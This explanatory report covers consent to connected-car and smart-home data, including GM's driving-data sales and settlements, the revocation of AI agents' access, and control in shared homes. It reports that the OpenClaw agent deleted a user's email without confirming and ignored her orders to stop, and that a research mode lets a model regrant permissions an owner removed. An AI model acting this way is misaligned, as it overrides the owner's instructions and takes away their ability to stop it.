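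Verisk and LexisNexis turned the Task B records into reports that typically covered six months of driving. Many drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer had to explain why it had refused them, cancelled their policy or raised their premium. Some then found hundreds of entries about themselves. One told GM's customer service, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

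GM earned more than $20 million from its sales to the two brokers, according to the states' complaint, as reported in *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026). The states say GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. That is roughly $2 a driver, not counting the location licences, while a single premium increase could easily cost a driver about $100.

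The sales to the brokers ended in March 2024, after *The New York Times* reported on them, and GM closed Smart Driver in June. Customers had not changed their consent, but the clicks that had supported the sales for years were no longer an adequate excuse once customers knew what had resulted from them.

### What the final order changes

The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines consent in almost the same words as the GDPR. Before a driver agrees, GM has to state, outside the privacy policy and the terms of service, what it will collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, so GM can no longer use one button for both tyre alerts and driving scores. GM also can't degrade a service because a driver refuses consent, unless the service technically needs the data.

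Other parts of the order apply regardless of the driver's consent. GM may collect only the data it reasonably needs for a stated purpose. The five-year ban on giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies applies even if the driver would agree to the sharing. Most of the remaining requirements last 20 years, with exceptions such as emergencies, court orders, repairs and product research.

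Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for data companies, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would hurt consumers and make it harder for smaller insurers to offer prices based on driving. The FTC (2026) answered that GM drivers can still send their data directly to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. Small insurers may indeed be unable to afford their own app. But a driver who installs an insurer's app at least knows that an insurer is collecting driving data, which the OnStar screens did not disclose.

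The order also makes deletion, rather than retention, the default for old data. GM may ask drivers whether it can keep their data, but if a driver hasn't answered after 30 days, GM has to delete it, except for what it needs for purposes such as safety investigations and lawsuits.

### The state cases and GM's defence

On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million, which goes to 35 states and the District of Columbia rather than to drivers. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026) announced that GM must get clear permission before it collects or shares driving and location data. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* also lists outside assessments of GM's privacy programme and oversight of dealerships among the terms. Under the settlement, neither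 a pre-ticked box nor acceptance of broad terms of service counts as consent. GM must also tell drivers when their data may affect their insurance.

California had settled separately with GM in May for $12.75 million, and its findings are the most useful for judging consent. GM's privacy policy said that it did not sell driving or location data, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). GM also had an internal compliance programme that required it to tell customers which parties might receive their information. It sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians anyway. Their insurance premiums didn't rise as a result, probably because California forbids insurers to use driving data to set rates.

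A driver in California had a company's promise, a privacy law and an insurance law, but only the insurance law prevented the financial harm. It worked because it restricted insurers, which had no use for the data if they couldn't set prices with it. It didn't stop GM from selling drivers' location data, and it also keeps careful drivers in California from earning a lower rate by sharing braking data. But it protected people equally well whether or not they had clicked "I Accept".

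Other cases are still open. Texas, which sued in 2024, is seeking a jury trial and up to $10,000 for each violation, Smalley reported. Arkansas was also still in court in May, according to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*. Iowa sued in February, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Sues General Motors for Illegal Business Practices* (2026). A nationwide private class action, in which GM relies on its user terms, was unresolved in November, according to The Dispute Index's *GM says its terms allowed driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026).

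GM has also argued, as quoted in Ratchet+Wrench's *Nebraska Sues GM Over OnStar Data Practices*, that owners must consent three times, the last time through an insurer, before an insurer receives their data from a third party. This may well be accurate, but all three approvals can be real without any of them covering GM's sale of the data. A driver accepts the OnStar terms, accepts the combined screen, and a year later asks for a quote and lets the insurer check reports about them. Each approval is on record. But by the third, GM has already sold the braking data to the company that compiled the report, and the first two screens didn't mention such a company.

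GM also told Insurance Journal (2025) that its commitments to the FTC went "above and beyond existing law", and in October 2026 it pointed out that it had ended Smart Driver two years earlier. If GM is right that its commitments exceed what the law already required, most other carmakers can still do less, because they have not signed an FTC order like GM's.

### Honda and Allstate

Under California's privacy law, a company may generally sell an adult's data until the person tells it to stop, so people's control over these sales depends on how easy it is to opt out. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency announced a $632,500 fine against Honda, partly for making it hard to opt out. Honda required people opting out to supply details such as their postal address and phone number, which was more than it needed to find their records. Its website let visitors accept every advertising cookie in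 one step but required two steps to refuse them. Honda also couldn't produce contracts with the advertising companies that received the data.

A company has good reason to check identities before it hands over a copy of somebody's location history. Honda applied that stricter check to requests to opt out of data sales, even though a stranger who falsely opts an owner out does the owner very little harm.

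In the same year, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity over driving data collected through phone apps, so the case didn't depend on carmakers' consent screens. ConsumerAffairs' *General Motors, OnStar sold consumer data without consent* mentioned the suit alongside the FTC's action. According to Texas, Arity paid app developers, including the maker of a family location-sharing app, to add its tracking code, and gathered driving data on more than 45 million Americans. Allstate replied that people consent in a simple and transparent way and that Arity complies with the law.

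When a phone's owner lets an app use their location, the permission also covers other companies' code running inside the app. A mother who agrees so that she can see her son on a map also gives Arity access if the app contains its code. The data could also be wrong. Texas alleged that Arity couldn't reliably tell who was driving, so a passenger in a speeding taxi might have the driver's behavior recorded as their own.

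### Where 21 cars sent data

Researchers can't demand contracts and emails as investigators can, so they have to work from what a car transmits. In September 2026 a team at Northeastern University, working with the testing organisation Consumer Reports, published *Automatic Transmission*, a study of 21 cars from model years 2022 to 2025 and 30 companion phone apps for such cars. Walford (2026) described the team's methods in *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars*.

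The researchers put one car at a time in a tent that blocks radio signals and connected it to their own Wi-Fi, which logged all the traffic the car sent over it. They recorded some cars parked and some in motion, including bursts of hard braking and swerving to imitate reckless driving. They also used every function they could in the apps. They accepted all the terms that the cars and apps presented.

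Nearly every carmaker sent driver-related data to outside companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap and Yahoo. The apps were worse than the cars, with 28 of the 30 contacting at least one advertising or analytics company. Seven apps, four from GM and one each for Honda, Nissan and Lincoln, shared a vehicle identification number together with an email address or a location. An advertising company can use that combination to match the car to a profile it already holds.

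The Cadillac Lyriq and Chevrolet Blazer were among the cars that contacted the most advertising and analytics companies, while the Buick Envista contacted none. GM makes all three, and the testers had agreed to everything in each. The difference must therefore have come from how GM built the cars rather than from what the driver had agreed to.

This method shows where a car sends data much better than what it sends, because encryption hides most of the contents. A connection to Google, for example, might carry a map request or an advertising identifier. The Wi-Fi log also leaves out anything a car sends only over its own mobile connection. The method's largest limitation is that it can't show what happens after the data arrives. GM's cars sent their location to GM, which passed it from its own storage to Wejo almost instantly. The researchers' log would have shown only the connection between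 the car and GM, not the sale to Wejo.

Because the testers always accepted, the study can't show whether refusing would have changed anything. Repeating it with the same cars but declining every prompt would directly test whether a driver's answer affects what data the car sends, and would cost little compared with building the tent.

### Assistants, agents and what they record

An assistant in the car can collect data that a brake sensor can't. Suppose a driver asks at 22:15 for a bar that stays open until two, then asks at 01:50 for the quickest way home. Telemetry would show a late trip, but the requests also suggest that the driver was at a bar, and an insurer might pay well for that information.

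Carmakers have made different promises about these conversations. When Volkswagen put ChatGPT into its IDA assistant, it promised to delete questions and answers immediately. Tesla tells owners that xAI processes what they say to Grok under xAI's own privacy policy, and that the conversations stay anonymous to Tesla and aren't linked to them or their car. If Volkswagen keeps its promise, no old conversations will remain to be reused. Under Tesla's terms, xAI is left with the transcript, and a spoken request can identify its speaker without an account name. A carmakers' association that includes GM told a court in 2020 that four random points in place and time are enough to identify a person with 95% accuracy. A driver could supply four places in one week by asking Grok for directions to home, work, a clinic and a school.

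Neither promise depends on the driver's consent, which may be a strength. A regulator can enforce a specific public promise, as one did against GM.

GM announced in October 2025 that it would bring Google's Gemini to its cars from 2026, but the GM order doesn't require consent for keeping what drivers say to the assistant, unless their words reveal a precise location. The order's definition of data that needs separate consent covers location, radio listening, trip times, and driving events such as hard braking, but not speech. If a driver asks the assistant where the nearest charger is, GM can use the car's location without first asking for consent, as long as it uses the location only to answer that question. GM must not mislead drivers about what it does with their words, and state laws may require more.

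The exception also assumes that a person starts each exchange. An agent that warms the car before its owner leaves might check the car's location every ten minutes all night, and nobody seems to have considered whether the owner "initiated" those checks. The order restrains GM but not the developer of an agent that the owner has connected to the car, so the same location data can reach a company bound only by its own terms.

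Much of the OnStar enrolment has a counterpart in the way people connect agents:

- **One approval for unrelated things.** Home MCP's single approval for the whole home would probably fail the test that GM now has to meet.
- **Someone else at the screen.** A dealer or a smart-home installer could set up an agent during the handover and earn a bonus for each one. An agent that configures its own Home MCP access doesn't earn a bonus, but its developer may benefit from wider access.
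- **Settings nobody changes.** From the 2019 model year, some GM cars had a switch that hid their location from GM. It was off by default, and few drivers would have seen a reason to look for it, since GM hadn't told them how often it collected their location. Home Assistant's broad default access for agents relies on owners in the same way.
- **A second use for old records.** Task A began as an internal project and became a product. An agent's logs, which a developer needs to find faults and investigate attacks, could follow the same path into training data or advertising.

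An agent's log would also reveal more than Task A's log. It can include what the owner asked for, what the agent read to do it, and which requests the owner refused. If the owner refuses to share bedroom footage, for example, a company can learn from the log that there is a camera in the bedroom.

### Selling data and carrying out commands

GM's case is much less relevant to whether an agent should be able to switch on an oven. People don't notice when their data is sold, and GM's drivers found out from a letter, sometimes years later. If an agent turns the heating off in January, anyone at home will be cold by evening. People who are at home can therefore correct a company's mistakes in controlling their devices far sooner than they can correct its use of their data.

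Confirmation prompts suit device actions better than data collection. An agent can ask before unlocking a door because that happens at one moment, but Task A produced 1,200 records an hour, too many for anyone to approve one by one. The sensible time to ask about data is before collection starts, when the company has to know its purposes and name the recipients. Companies can do this, although GM failed to.

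The financial incentives also differ. GM gained from every additional driver it enrolled, but nobody profits when an agent unlocks the wrong door, and the agent's developer may have to pay for the mistake. An electricity supplier is an exception, because it can profit when its agent delays a customer's charging. For most commands, though, the danger is error or attack, and proof that a company sold data without its customers' knowledge is no reason to think it would be careless with their locks.

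Some commands create data that companies can sell. An agent that starts the car at 07:40 every weekday leaves a record of when the house will be empty, which the owner wasn't thinking about when they agreed to have the windscreen warmed. Asking for separate consent to the command and to keeping its history would deal with this, but owners would have to answer one more question.

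## Can permission be taken back?

An owner who changes their mind about an agent may want to stop what it is doing, block future actions, undo past ones, or erase the data it has copied. A "disconnect" button usually only blocks future actions. Suppose an agent is preheating the oven, has rewritten the heating schedule and has sent a week of camera clips to its developer. If the owner disconnects the agent, it can't send the devices any more commands, including one to turn off the oven. The oven stays on, the new heating schedule stays in place and the developer still has the clips.

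### An agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, set the open-source agent OpenClaw to work on her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages without asking. She wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and "had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The agent was running on the Mac mini. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had repeatedly told the agent to stop.

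Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where telling it to check with her had worked, and then used it on her real inbox, which was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue said her instruction to ask first was lost during compaction.

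It is unclear how much she lost. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the database describes only an attempt. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise gave very little assurance, because it too was text in a conversation that the software might later summarise.

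Yan begins *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with this case and concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may step in too late. Yue's rule and her orders to stop were both messages that worked only if the model read and followed them. She stopped the agent by going to the machine that ran it. Someone whose agent runs in a company's data centre can't do that, so they need a stop control on the platform, outside the model, that rejects every call the agent makes.

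Even a perfect stop control helps only with actions that take time, such as deleting thousands of emails, heating an oven or vacuuming a floor. An agent can unlock a door with a single command, and the owner will probably find out afterwards.

### How a token stops working

To block future actions, the owner normally opens the list of connected apps in their account and removes the agent. The platform then cancels the refresh token, so the agent can't get new access tokens. The access token it already has may keep working, depending on how the service checks it. If the service looks up each token in a central record, it will refuse the agent's next call. But some services check only that the token has a valid signature and hasn't expired, which is faster but lets a cancelled token keep working until its expiry time.

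If tokens last one hour and a user disconnects the agent at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. An agent that takes 51 actions a day would take about one more in half an hour. Google warns developers that a revocation may take some time to have full effect.

An app that keeps renewing a one-hour token for three years has, in effect, a three-year permission. Home Assistant's ten-year tokens also last far too long for an agent somebody tried once, but deleting one works immediately because the server that issued it also checks it. A service protects owners best if it checks every call and ends the agent's permission unless a person renews it.

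### Access through another route

Removing a permission may change nothing if another one covers the same thing. Sharma and Grossman warn about this in AC4A, their system for permissions arranged in trees. If an agent may already read a whole year of a calendar, AC4A flags a new permission for October as redundant. But if the owner grants October first and the year later, both permissions stay on the list, and the agent can still read October after the owner deletes the October permission. Users have to keep track of such overlaps themselves.

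In a home, the owner might allow an agent to read the doorbell camera in September and all the outdoor cameras in November, then think better of the doorbell. AC4A could catch this with the subtraction it already uses to check calls. Before removing a permission, it would work out what the agent would really lose:

Lost = Removed − (Have₁ ∪ Have₂ ∪ … ∪ Haveₙ)

Here, the "Have" terms are the permissions that would remain for the same action. The doorbell is one of the outdoor cameras, so subtracting all the outdoor cameras from it leaves nothing. The screen could therefore warn the owner that removing the doorbell permission would have no effect.

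One of AC4A's settings, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO mode, can restore a permission the owner has removed. When the agent is blocked, a language model works out which permission it was missing and grants it, and the agent tries again. If an owner removes the agent's access to the nursery camera, the agent may therefore regain it the next time it tries to get a clip. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure and suits only experiments or cases where a record of events is enough.

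One platform's permission list can't show where access granted through different companies overlaps. For example, an owner might remove an app from their Tesla account but leave its digital key in the car. The app could no longer send commands through Tesla's servers, but a computer with that key could still unlock the car over Bluetooth from the driveway.

An owner who disconnects an agent can also easily overlook the routines it wrote. If an agent saves a "good night" routine in the home platform, the platform runs it every night under the owner's account, even after the agent loses access. The platform could record which routines an agent wrote and list them when the owner disconnects the agent. Deleting them all automatically would be a mistake, since one may be keeping the pipes from freezing.

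The same record would help the owner undo changes. The owner can't rely on the agent for this, because it may have lost track of what it did and would need the access the owner has just removed. A copy of the settings saved before the agent was installed is better, but the owner would still have to judge which of them suit current conditions. For example, restoring September's heating schedule in January would undo the agent's changes but leave the house cold.

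### Revocation in research systems and commercial agents

Designers of permission systems have mostly focused on how people grant access. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those only between sessions. Two other systems learn from what the user allows or denies, but the user can't prevent or reverse that learning. If someone once let a neighbour see a clip, the system could treat that as a lasting preference.

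Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office tasks, was an exception. When Michael and Roesner tested it in late May and early June 2026, a new session started without the folder permissions of earlier ones. Old sessions stayed in the app's history, though, and could still read or delete files in the folder when reopened. This contradicted the app's own warning. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were changing a setting in the computer's operating system, where a suitable one existed, and uninstalling the app.

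Anthropic has since changed how Cowork runs. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide last updated on 14 September, reports that the agent has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July, although existing desktop installations can still run it locally. Michael and Roesner's result, though good evidence about the version they tested, is therefore weak evidence about the one most new users get.

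After revoking a permission, the researchers asked the agent to repeat the task and checked whether it failed. An owner who has just disconnected an agent can run the same test at home by asking it to switch on a lamp. If the lamp comes on, the agent still has some way to control it. If it doesn't, the owner knows only that the agent can't control that lamp in the way it tried, so it is worth testing the car too.

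### Stopping a device safely

If an agent stops halfway through a task, the device it controls may keep doing whatever it was last told to do. An email agent that stops halfway leaves the inbox in a mess, but the mess doesn't get worse. The table compares what happens when an agent loses access with what a household would probably want.

| Device | If the agent just loses access | Safer result |
|---|---|---|
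| Oven, preheating | Stays on | Switches off when its own timer runs out |
| Heating, turned off on a freezing night | Stays off | Returns to the household's minimum temperature |
| Front door, unlocked for a visitor | Stays unlocked | Locks after a few minutes but still opens from inside |
| Main water valve, closed because of a leak | Stays closed | Stays closed until a person opens it |
| Car, steering itself to a destination the agent set | Keeps following the route | Keeps following it until the driver picks another or takes over |

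No single rule, such as "turn everything off", would produce all five safer results. Each device also has to reach its safe state by itself, because the agent is gone and the platform may be offline. For the oven, the simplest way is to include a time limit in the starting command, such as "heat to 200 °C for 40 minutes". That command is safe to abandon because the oven doesn't need a second one to turn it off.

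The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes cutting the power at once from bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. A user can cut an oven's power at any time, but a moving car needs a controlled stop first. Under United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping, a car whose driver doesn't respond to a request to take over has to slow down with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 110 km/h takes nearly eight seconds and about 117 metres. A stop button for an agent in a car should therefore end the agent's control but leave the car's own systems running.

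Physical controls matter most when the software has failed. A knob on the oven, a thumb-turn on the inside of the door and a brake pedal all work without a token, and anyone within reach can use them. But this is true only if the maker has kept them independent of the electronics. In September 2025, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars after reports that the electronic door handles had stopped working and that some parents had broken a window to reach a child inside.

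Switching off a device doesn't revoke an agent's permission to control it. If someone turns off a lamp at the wall, the agent can operate it again as soon as the power is back on. Unplugging the router cuts off an agent in the cloud, but it may also cut off leak and smoke alerts, and routines stored on a hub in the house will keep running. If an oven is heating an empty kitchen, though, switching it off is more urgent than revoking permission in the account settings.

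### Copies that remain

Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected the personal assistant Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Three hours later, it summarised her emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), the connection was off, and the last email Instinct had stored dated from before she disconnected it. Revocation had worked as designed, but Instinct was still searching copies of her emails that it had made earlier.

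Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after the incident, users can revoke access to their Google data in the settings or by telling the agent. To remove data Instinct has already collected, they must separately request deletion or delete their account. Telling the agent is convenient, but after Yue's experience it would be wiser to revoke access through the Google account, which doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

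Training is even harder to reverse, because removing one family's habits from a trained model is not as simple as deleting a camera clip. Instinct doesn't train models on data it receives directly from Google Workspace, but it may train them on other information unless the user opts out. Opting out applies only to future training, so Instinct may keep using models that have already learned from that person's data.

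### The right to withdraw consent

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the example of a ticket seller that collects consent to marketing with one click online but makes customers phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw it. The seller breaks the rule even though the call is free. The Board also says that a person who consented through a device's own interface should be able to withdraw consent through that interface.

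Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful, but a company that relied only on consent must then stop using the data, including storing it for later searches. If the person asks for erasure, the company normally has a month to respond and must tell others who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But it may keep data for which it has another legal basis, such as a contract or a duty to keep records.

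Requiring that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give suits agents less well than cookie banners, because the standard is relative. Connecting an agent to Google's Home MCP is laborious, so an equally laborious disconnection procedure would meet the standard, even if the user needed to stop the agent quickly because the oven was on. For devices, a better requirement would be that one action stops the agent, however long the setup took.

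### One household disconnects an agent

Suppose a family in Ohio disconnects a cloud-based agent from Google Home at 18:00 on Sunday 1 November 2026. The agent is also separately connected to the family's Tesla, and the family has talked to Google's Gemini about the house. The timeline uses a one-hour token and the 60 days of event video in Google's Advanced plan. The periods for Gemini come from *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (Jackson, 2026), a newsletter guide to Google's privacy settings.

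| When | What happens | What the family can do |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Google stops renewing the agent's access, but the oven it turned on keeps heating | Turn the oven off by hand |
| By 19:00 | The agent's last access token expires, if Google hasn't already blocked it | Wait |
| 23:00, every night | A routine the agent wrote switches off the hall camera | Delete the routine |
| 07:40 on Monday | The agent warms up the car as usual | Remove it from the Tesla account, and its key from the car |
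| 18:00 on Wednesday | The 72 hours end for which Google holds Gemini chats even with activity saving off | Wait |
| 31 December | The last event video from before the disconnection drops out of Google's history | Delete it earlier |
| Up to November 2029 | Google may still hold Gemini chats that a human reviewer read, detached from the account | Nothing, even if they deleted the chats in 2026 |
| No fixed date | The agent's developer keeps its copies of the clips and its notes on the family | Request deletion |
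| Possibly never | A model trained on the family's requests stays in use | Opt out of further training |

Removing the agent from Google Home dealt with only the first two rows, not the oven. The family might reasonably have thought they had finished at 18:01. The night-time routine is probably the worst of what remains, because it leaves the hall without a working camera and nobody has a reason to check for the routine.

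### Selling a home or a car

When a home or car changes hands, a forgotten permission puts the new owner at risk, even though someone else granted it. In 2017, Charles Henderson, a security researcher at IBM, said he could still find and unlock a car through the maker's app years after trading it in. He had wiped his data from the car beforehand, but the permission was stored in the carmaker's system, where the new owner couldn't see it.

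The overlap that Sharma and Grossman warn about also occurred with Google's Nest cameras in 2019. A man who had sold his camera found that he could still see pictures from the buyer's home. He had removed the camera from his Nest account, but he had also linked it to Wink, another smart-home service, and that link still worked. Google fixed the fault after journalists reproduced it.

The Matter standard makes it normal for several platforms to control one device, because a Matter device can belong to at least five at once. Removing a lock from Google Home leaves it connected to the others. A factory reset removes them all, and it usually requires pressing something on the device, so the buyer is well placed to do it. For products that reach the EU market from December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to let users permanently remove all their data and settings, securely and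 easily. The Act doesn't cover cars, and resetting a car's screen may not affect the maker's records, so a buyer should also have the carmaker transfer the account and confirm that no other user remains.

Agents add a new problem when a home is sold, because the seller's agent may still have notes on where the cameras point, which window doesn't latch and what the alarm code is. The buyer has no account through which to ask for the notes to be deleted, but can make some of them useless by changing the alarm code and the Wi-Fi password and fixing the window.

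## Whose permission counts in a shared home or car?

The account holder grants the agent's permissions, and everyone else in the home or car has to accept them. A landlord may control the lock on a tenant's front door, and an assistant in a car may hear what the passengers say. The buyer of a house can change the alarm code and start again, but a partner, child, lodger or carer usually can't, because the agent belongs to somebody they live with or work for.

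Companies mostly leave this question to the account holder. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), an analysis of major brands' privacy policies, found that policies that mention bystanders tend to do so in obscure disclaimers that make the device owner responsible for them. The policies gave owners almost no practical help. A host would have to explain the agent's camera access as soon as a guest arrived, and few hosts will.

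### Who has power in Google Home

Google gives each person in a home one of two roles. Admins can add and remove people and devices, see all the history, and share the home's devices and data with partner services, which presumably includes connecting an agent. Members can use basic controls, such as a camera's live view. An Admin can also give a Member "Settings" access, to fully control devices and automations, and "Activity" access, to see the camera, lock and presence history. Both apply to the whole home, so an Admin can't show a lodger the front-door history without also showing the hall camera's.

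Google advises people to make a trusted partner an Admin. Two Admins have equal powers, including the power to remove each other, so in a bitter separation whoever acts first may shut the other out. The inequality is greater if only one partner is an Admin. If the other is a Member without Activity access, her partner's agent can view recorded footage of her that she can't view herself. The agent may also be able to read the thermostat's history, which Google can keep for up to two years.

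Children under 13 join as Members with Settings and Activity switched off, and only a parent in the family's Google group can invite them. They can't change parental controls or the library of familiar faces. CE Pro reported in *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* (2025) that they can switch on lights, play music and unlock the front door after school. Google therefore lets an 11-year-old open a lock that it won't let an agent open. These rules limit what a child can do with the home, but not what anyone else can find out about the child.

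Roles in an app, such as administrator, often follow roles in a family. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, also asked participants about their own homes. In many of these homes, men managed the devices and permissions, while women were more often recorded. One participant said of a man at home, "He sees himself as the head of the family". Participants who had been filmed by employers at work were sometimes the administrators at home, and some of them took care to protect relatives and neighbours.

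### What the children did after school

Suppose a mother tries one of Google's examples for Home MCP and asks her agent what the children did after school. Her son is 11, and her 15-year-old daughter brought a friend home. The children's father is also an Admin but doesn't know about the agent.

| Step | Whose agreement the system needs | Who else should have a say |
|---|---|---|
| A camera records the hall | The Admin who installed it | The father and the daughter |
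| The mother connects the agent | The mother | The father, since the agent can read footage of him too |
| The agent describes the afternoon | Nobody else | The daughter, and the friend or her parents |
| The agent's developer keeps the clips | The mother, who accepted its terms | Both parents, and the friend or her parents |
| The father asks the agent about the mother's afternoon | Nobody else, if he can use the agent | The mother |

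Parents can reasonably decide for an 11-year-old, and they have good reason to know that he got home. The daughter is old enough to have an opinion about whether her mother should get a written account of her afternoon. Her parents might overrule her, for example after a break-in, but she should at least know that the agent is watching. The friend had no chance to object to being watched.

The mother could avoid most of this by asking a narrower question. If she only wants to know whether both children are home, the platform could answer "yes" from the lock's record of who came in. No footage would leave the house, and the agent would receive no information about the friend.

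Google's own assistant can answer single questions, but it can also save instructions. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* gives the example "Focus my Home Brief on kids' activities." A parent who was worried once can easily end up getting regular reports on their children.

### Research on shared homes

Owners think about access in terms of particular people and functions, rather than two roles. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people which functions of a smart home should be available to people such as a spouse, a child, a babysitter or a neighbour. The answers differed starkly between people and between functions of the same device. For example, a parent might let a young child play music on a speaker but not order goods with it. The researchers concluded that systems should control access by function,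 with conditions such as the time of day or where a person is.

Households may not use access controls even when they have them. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app that set permissions by a person's role or location and notified people of what others had done. Seven households tried it for a month and made little use of the access controls, largely because they trusted each other. Zeng and Roesner did not set out to study hostile households, and their results from seven cooperative ones can't show how the controls would work there. An agent also changes the reasons for using access controls, because people who trust each other with the lights may still not want each other to have a searchable record of their days.

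Little of the newer research on AI assistants takes place in homes. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built for one user that came to involve other people. It identifies 118 distinct risks, including 31 in organisations, six in households and one in a vehicle. Some shared voice assistants repeated one person's confidences to someone else who asked later. Others mistook a person speaking nearby for the main user, which could let a visitor change a request or access the owner's information.

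Part of the cause is the format in which models receive messages. It usually has a single "user" role, so software has to paste a father's request and his daughter's into one message with their names attached. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe what an agent with several users should do instead. It should choose, among the actions the rules permit, the one that maximises

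w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each U measures how well the action serves one person and each w is that person's priority. Suppose the father wants 17 °C and the daughter 21 °C, and each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference from the temperature they want. With equal priorities the agent sets 19 °C. If the father counts three times as much, it sets 18 °C. That is a decent way to run a thermostat, but a father's strong wish to watch his daughter's bedroom shouldn't be able to outweigh her objection. That limit belongs in the rules about what the agent may do at all.

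Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on invented office scenarios. The models were much worse at following instructions when users gave conflicting ones, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. Newer models may do better, but the hardest problem in a home is that families have no agreed ranking. The office tests didn't include this problem because each employee had an authority level from 1 to 10, so the agent knew that a chief executive outranked an engineer. An agent that asked a family for a ranking would probably get it from whoever set up the account.

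### Abuse through homes and cars

An account holder's power over other people matters most when the account holder is abusive. In 2018, women told domestic-violence shelters that their air conditioning turned itself on and off, that the code on the front door changed every day, or that the doorbell rang when nobody was there. Some thought they were going mad. *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites these accounts from *The New York Times*. The newspaper reported that abusers were operating the devices from their phones, sometimes after moving out.

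Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has heard similar reports about cars. According to GC News' *eSafety warns smart car features can be misused in domestic violence*, abusers have read a partner's trip history, locked the doors remotely, changed the heating to intimidate her, and used a kill switch to stop her driving beyond a certain distance.

The features involved are common. *No Safe Distance*, a report published in November by researchers at the University of New South Wales, examined 15 car brands sold in Australia. It found that 87% offered remote unlocking or access, 80% offered remote climate control, and 60% could send an alert when the car left a chosen area, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026). These figures don't measure how often people misuse the features. A victim who discovers misuse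 may have no way to switch the feature off. Katharine Kemp, one of the researchers, thinks some functions carry so much risk for so little benefit that carmakers shouldn't offer them.

None of this requires an AI agent, but an agent would make it less work. Someone who now has to scroll through hours of doorbell clips could ask the agent for a list of visitors every evening. An abuser can also blame the agent for his own actions. Because agents do make mistakes, a woman whose heating keeps going off at night can't tell whether her partner is doing it or the agent has misread a sensor. If every resident could see a log of who or what had asked for each action, that lie would be harder to maintain.

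### Laws that cut off remote access

*On the Road to Risk*, an October 2026 analysis by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that recent state laws have begun to address the danger from connected cars but leave major gaps. California has gone further than most places, with one law for home devices and another for cars. The home law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. The table compares the home law, as given in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), with the amended car law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026).

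| | Home devices (SB 50) | Cars (SB 1394, amended by SB 719) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Two business days to cut off access or explain how to reset the device | Two business days to cut off access |
| Proof of abuse | A police report, a court order, or a signed statement from someone such as a doctor or social worker | None |
| Proof of possession | A document showing exclusive possession or control | The car's title or a court order |
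| Approval from other account holders | The company can't require it | The company can't require it |
| What the other person learns | The company must not tell them about the cut-off | The company must not give them later information about the requester or the car |

Although two business days is fast for a company, it is slow for somebody in danger, since a request sent on a Friday evening may not take effect until Tuesday. A smart-home company can also comply without removing anyone's access, by explaining how anyone next to the device can reset it without a PIN. This may be quicker, but the survivor then has to set up the device again.

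The ban on telling the abuser came from the committee, which stressed that leaving is the most dangerous time in an abusive relationship. Under the earlier version, the company would only have had to warn the survivor of the date when it planned to tell him. Google's ordinary procedure for removing someone from a home notifies that person, so a survivor who uses the app's "Remove" button instead of the legal procedure may alert her abuser. Google also warns that removing a person can delete video history, which she might need as evidence.

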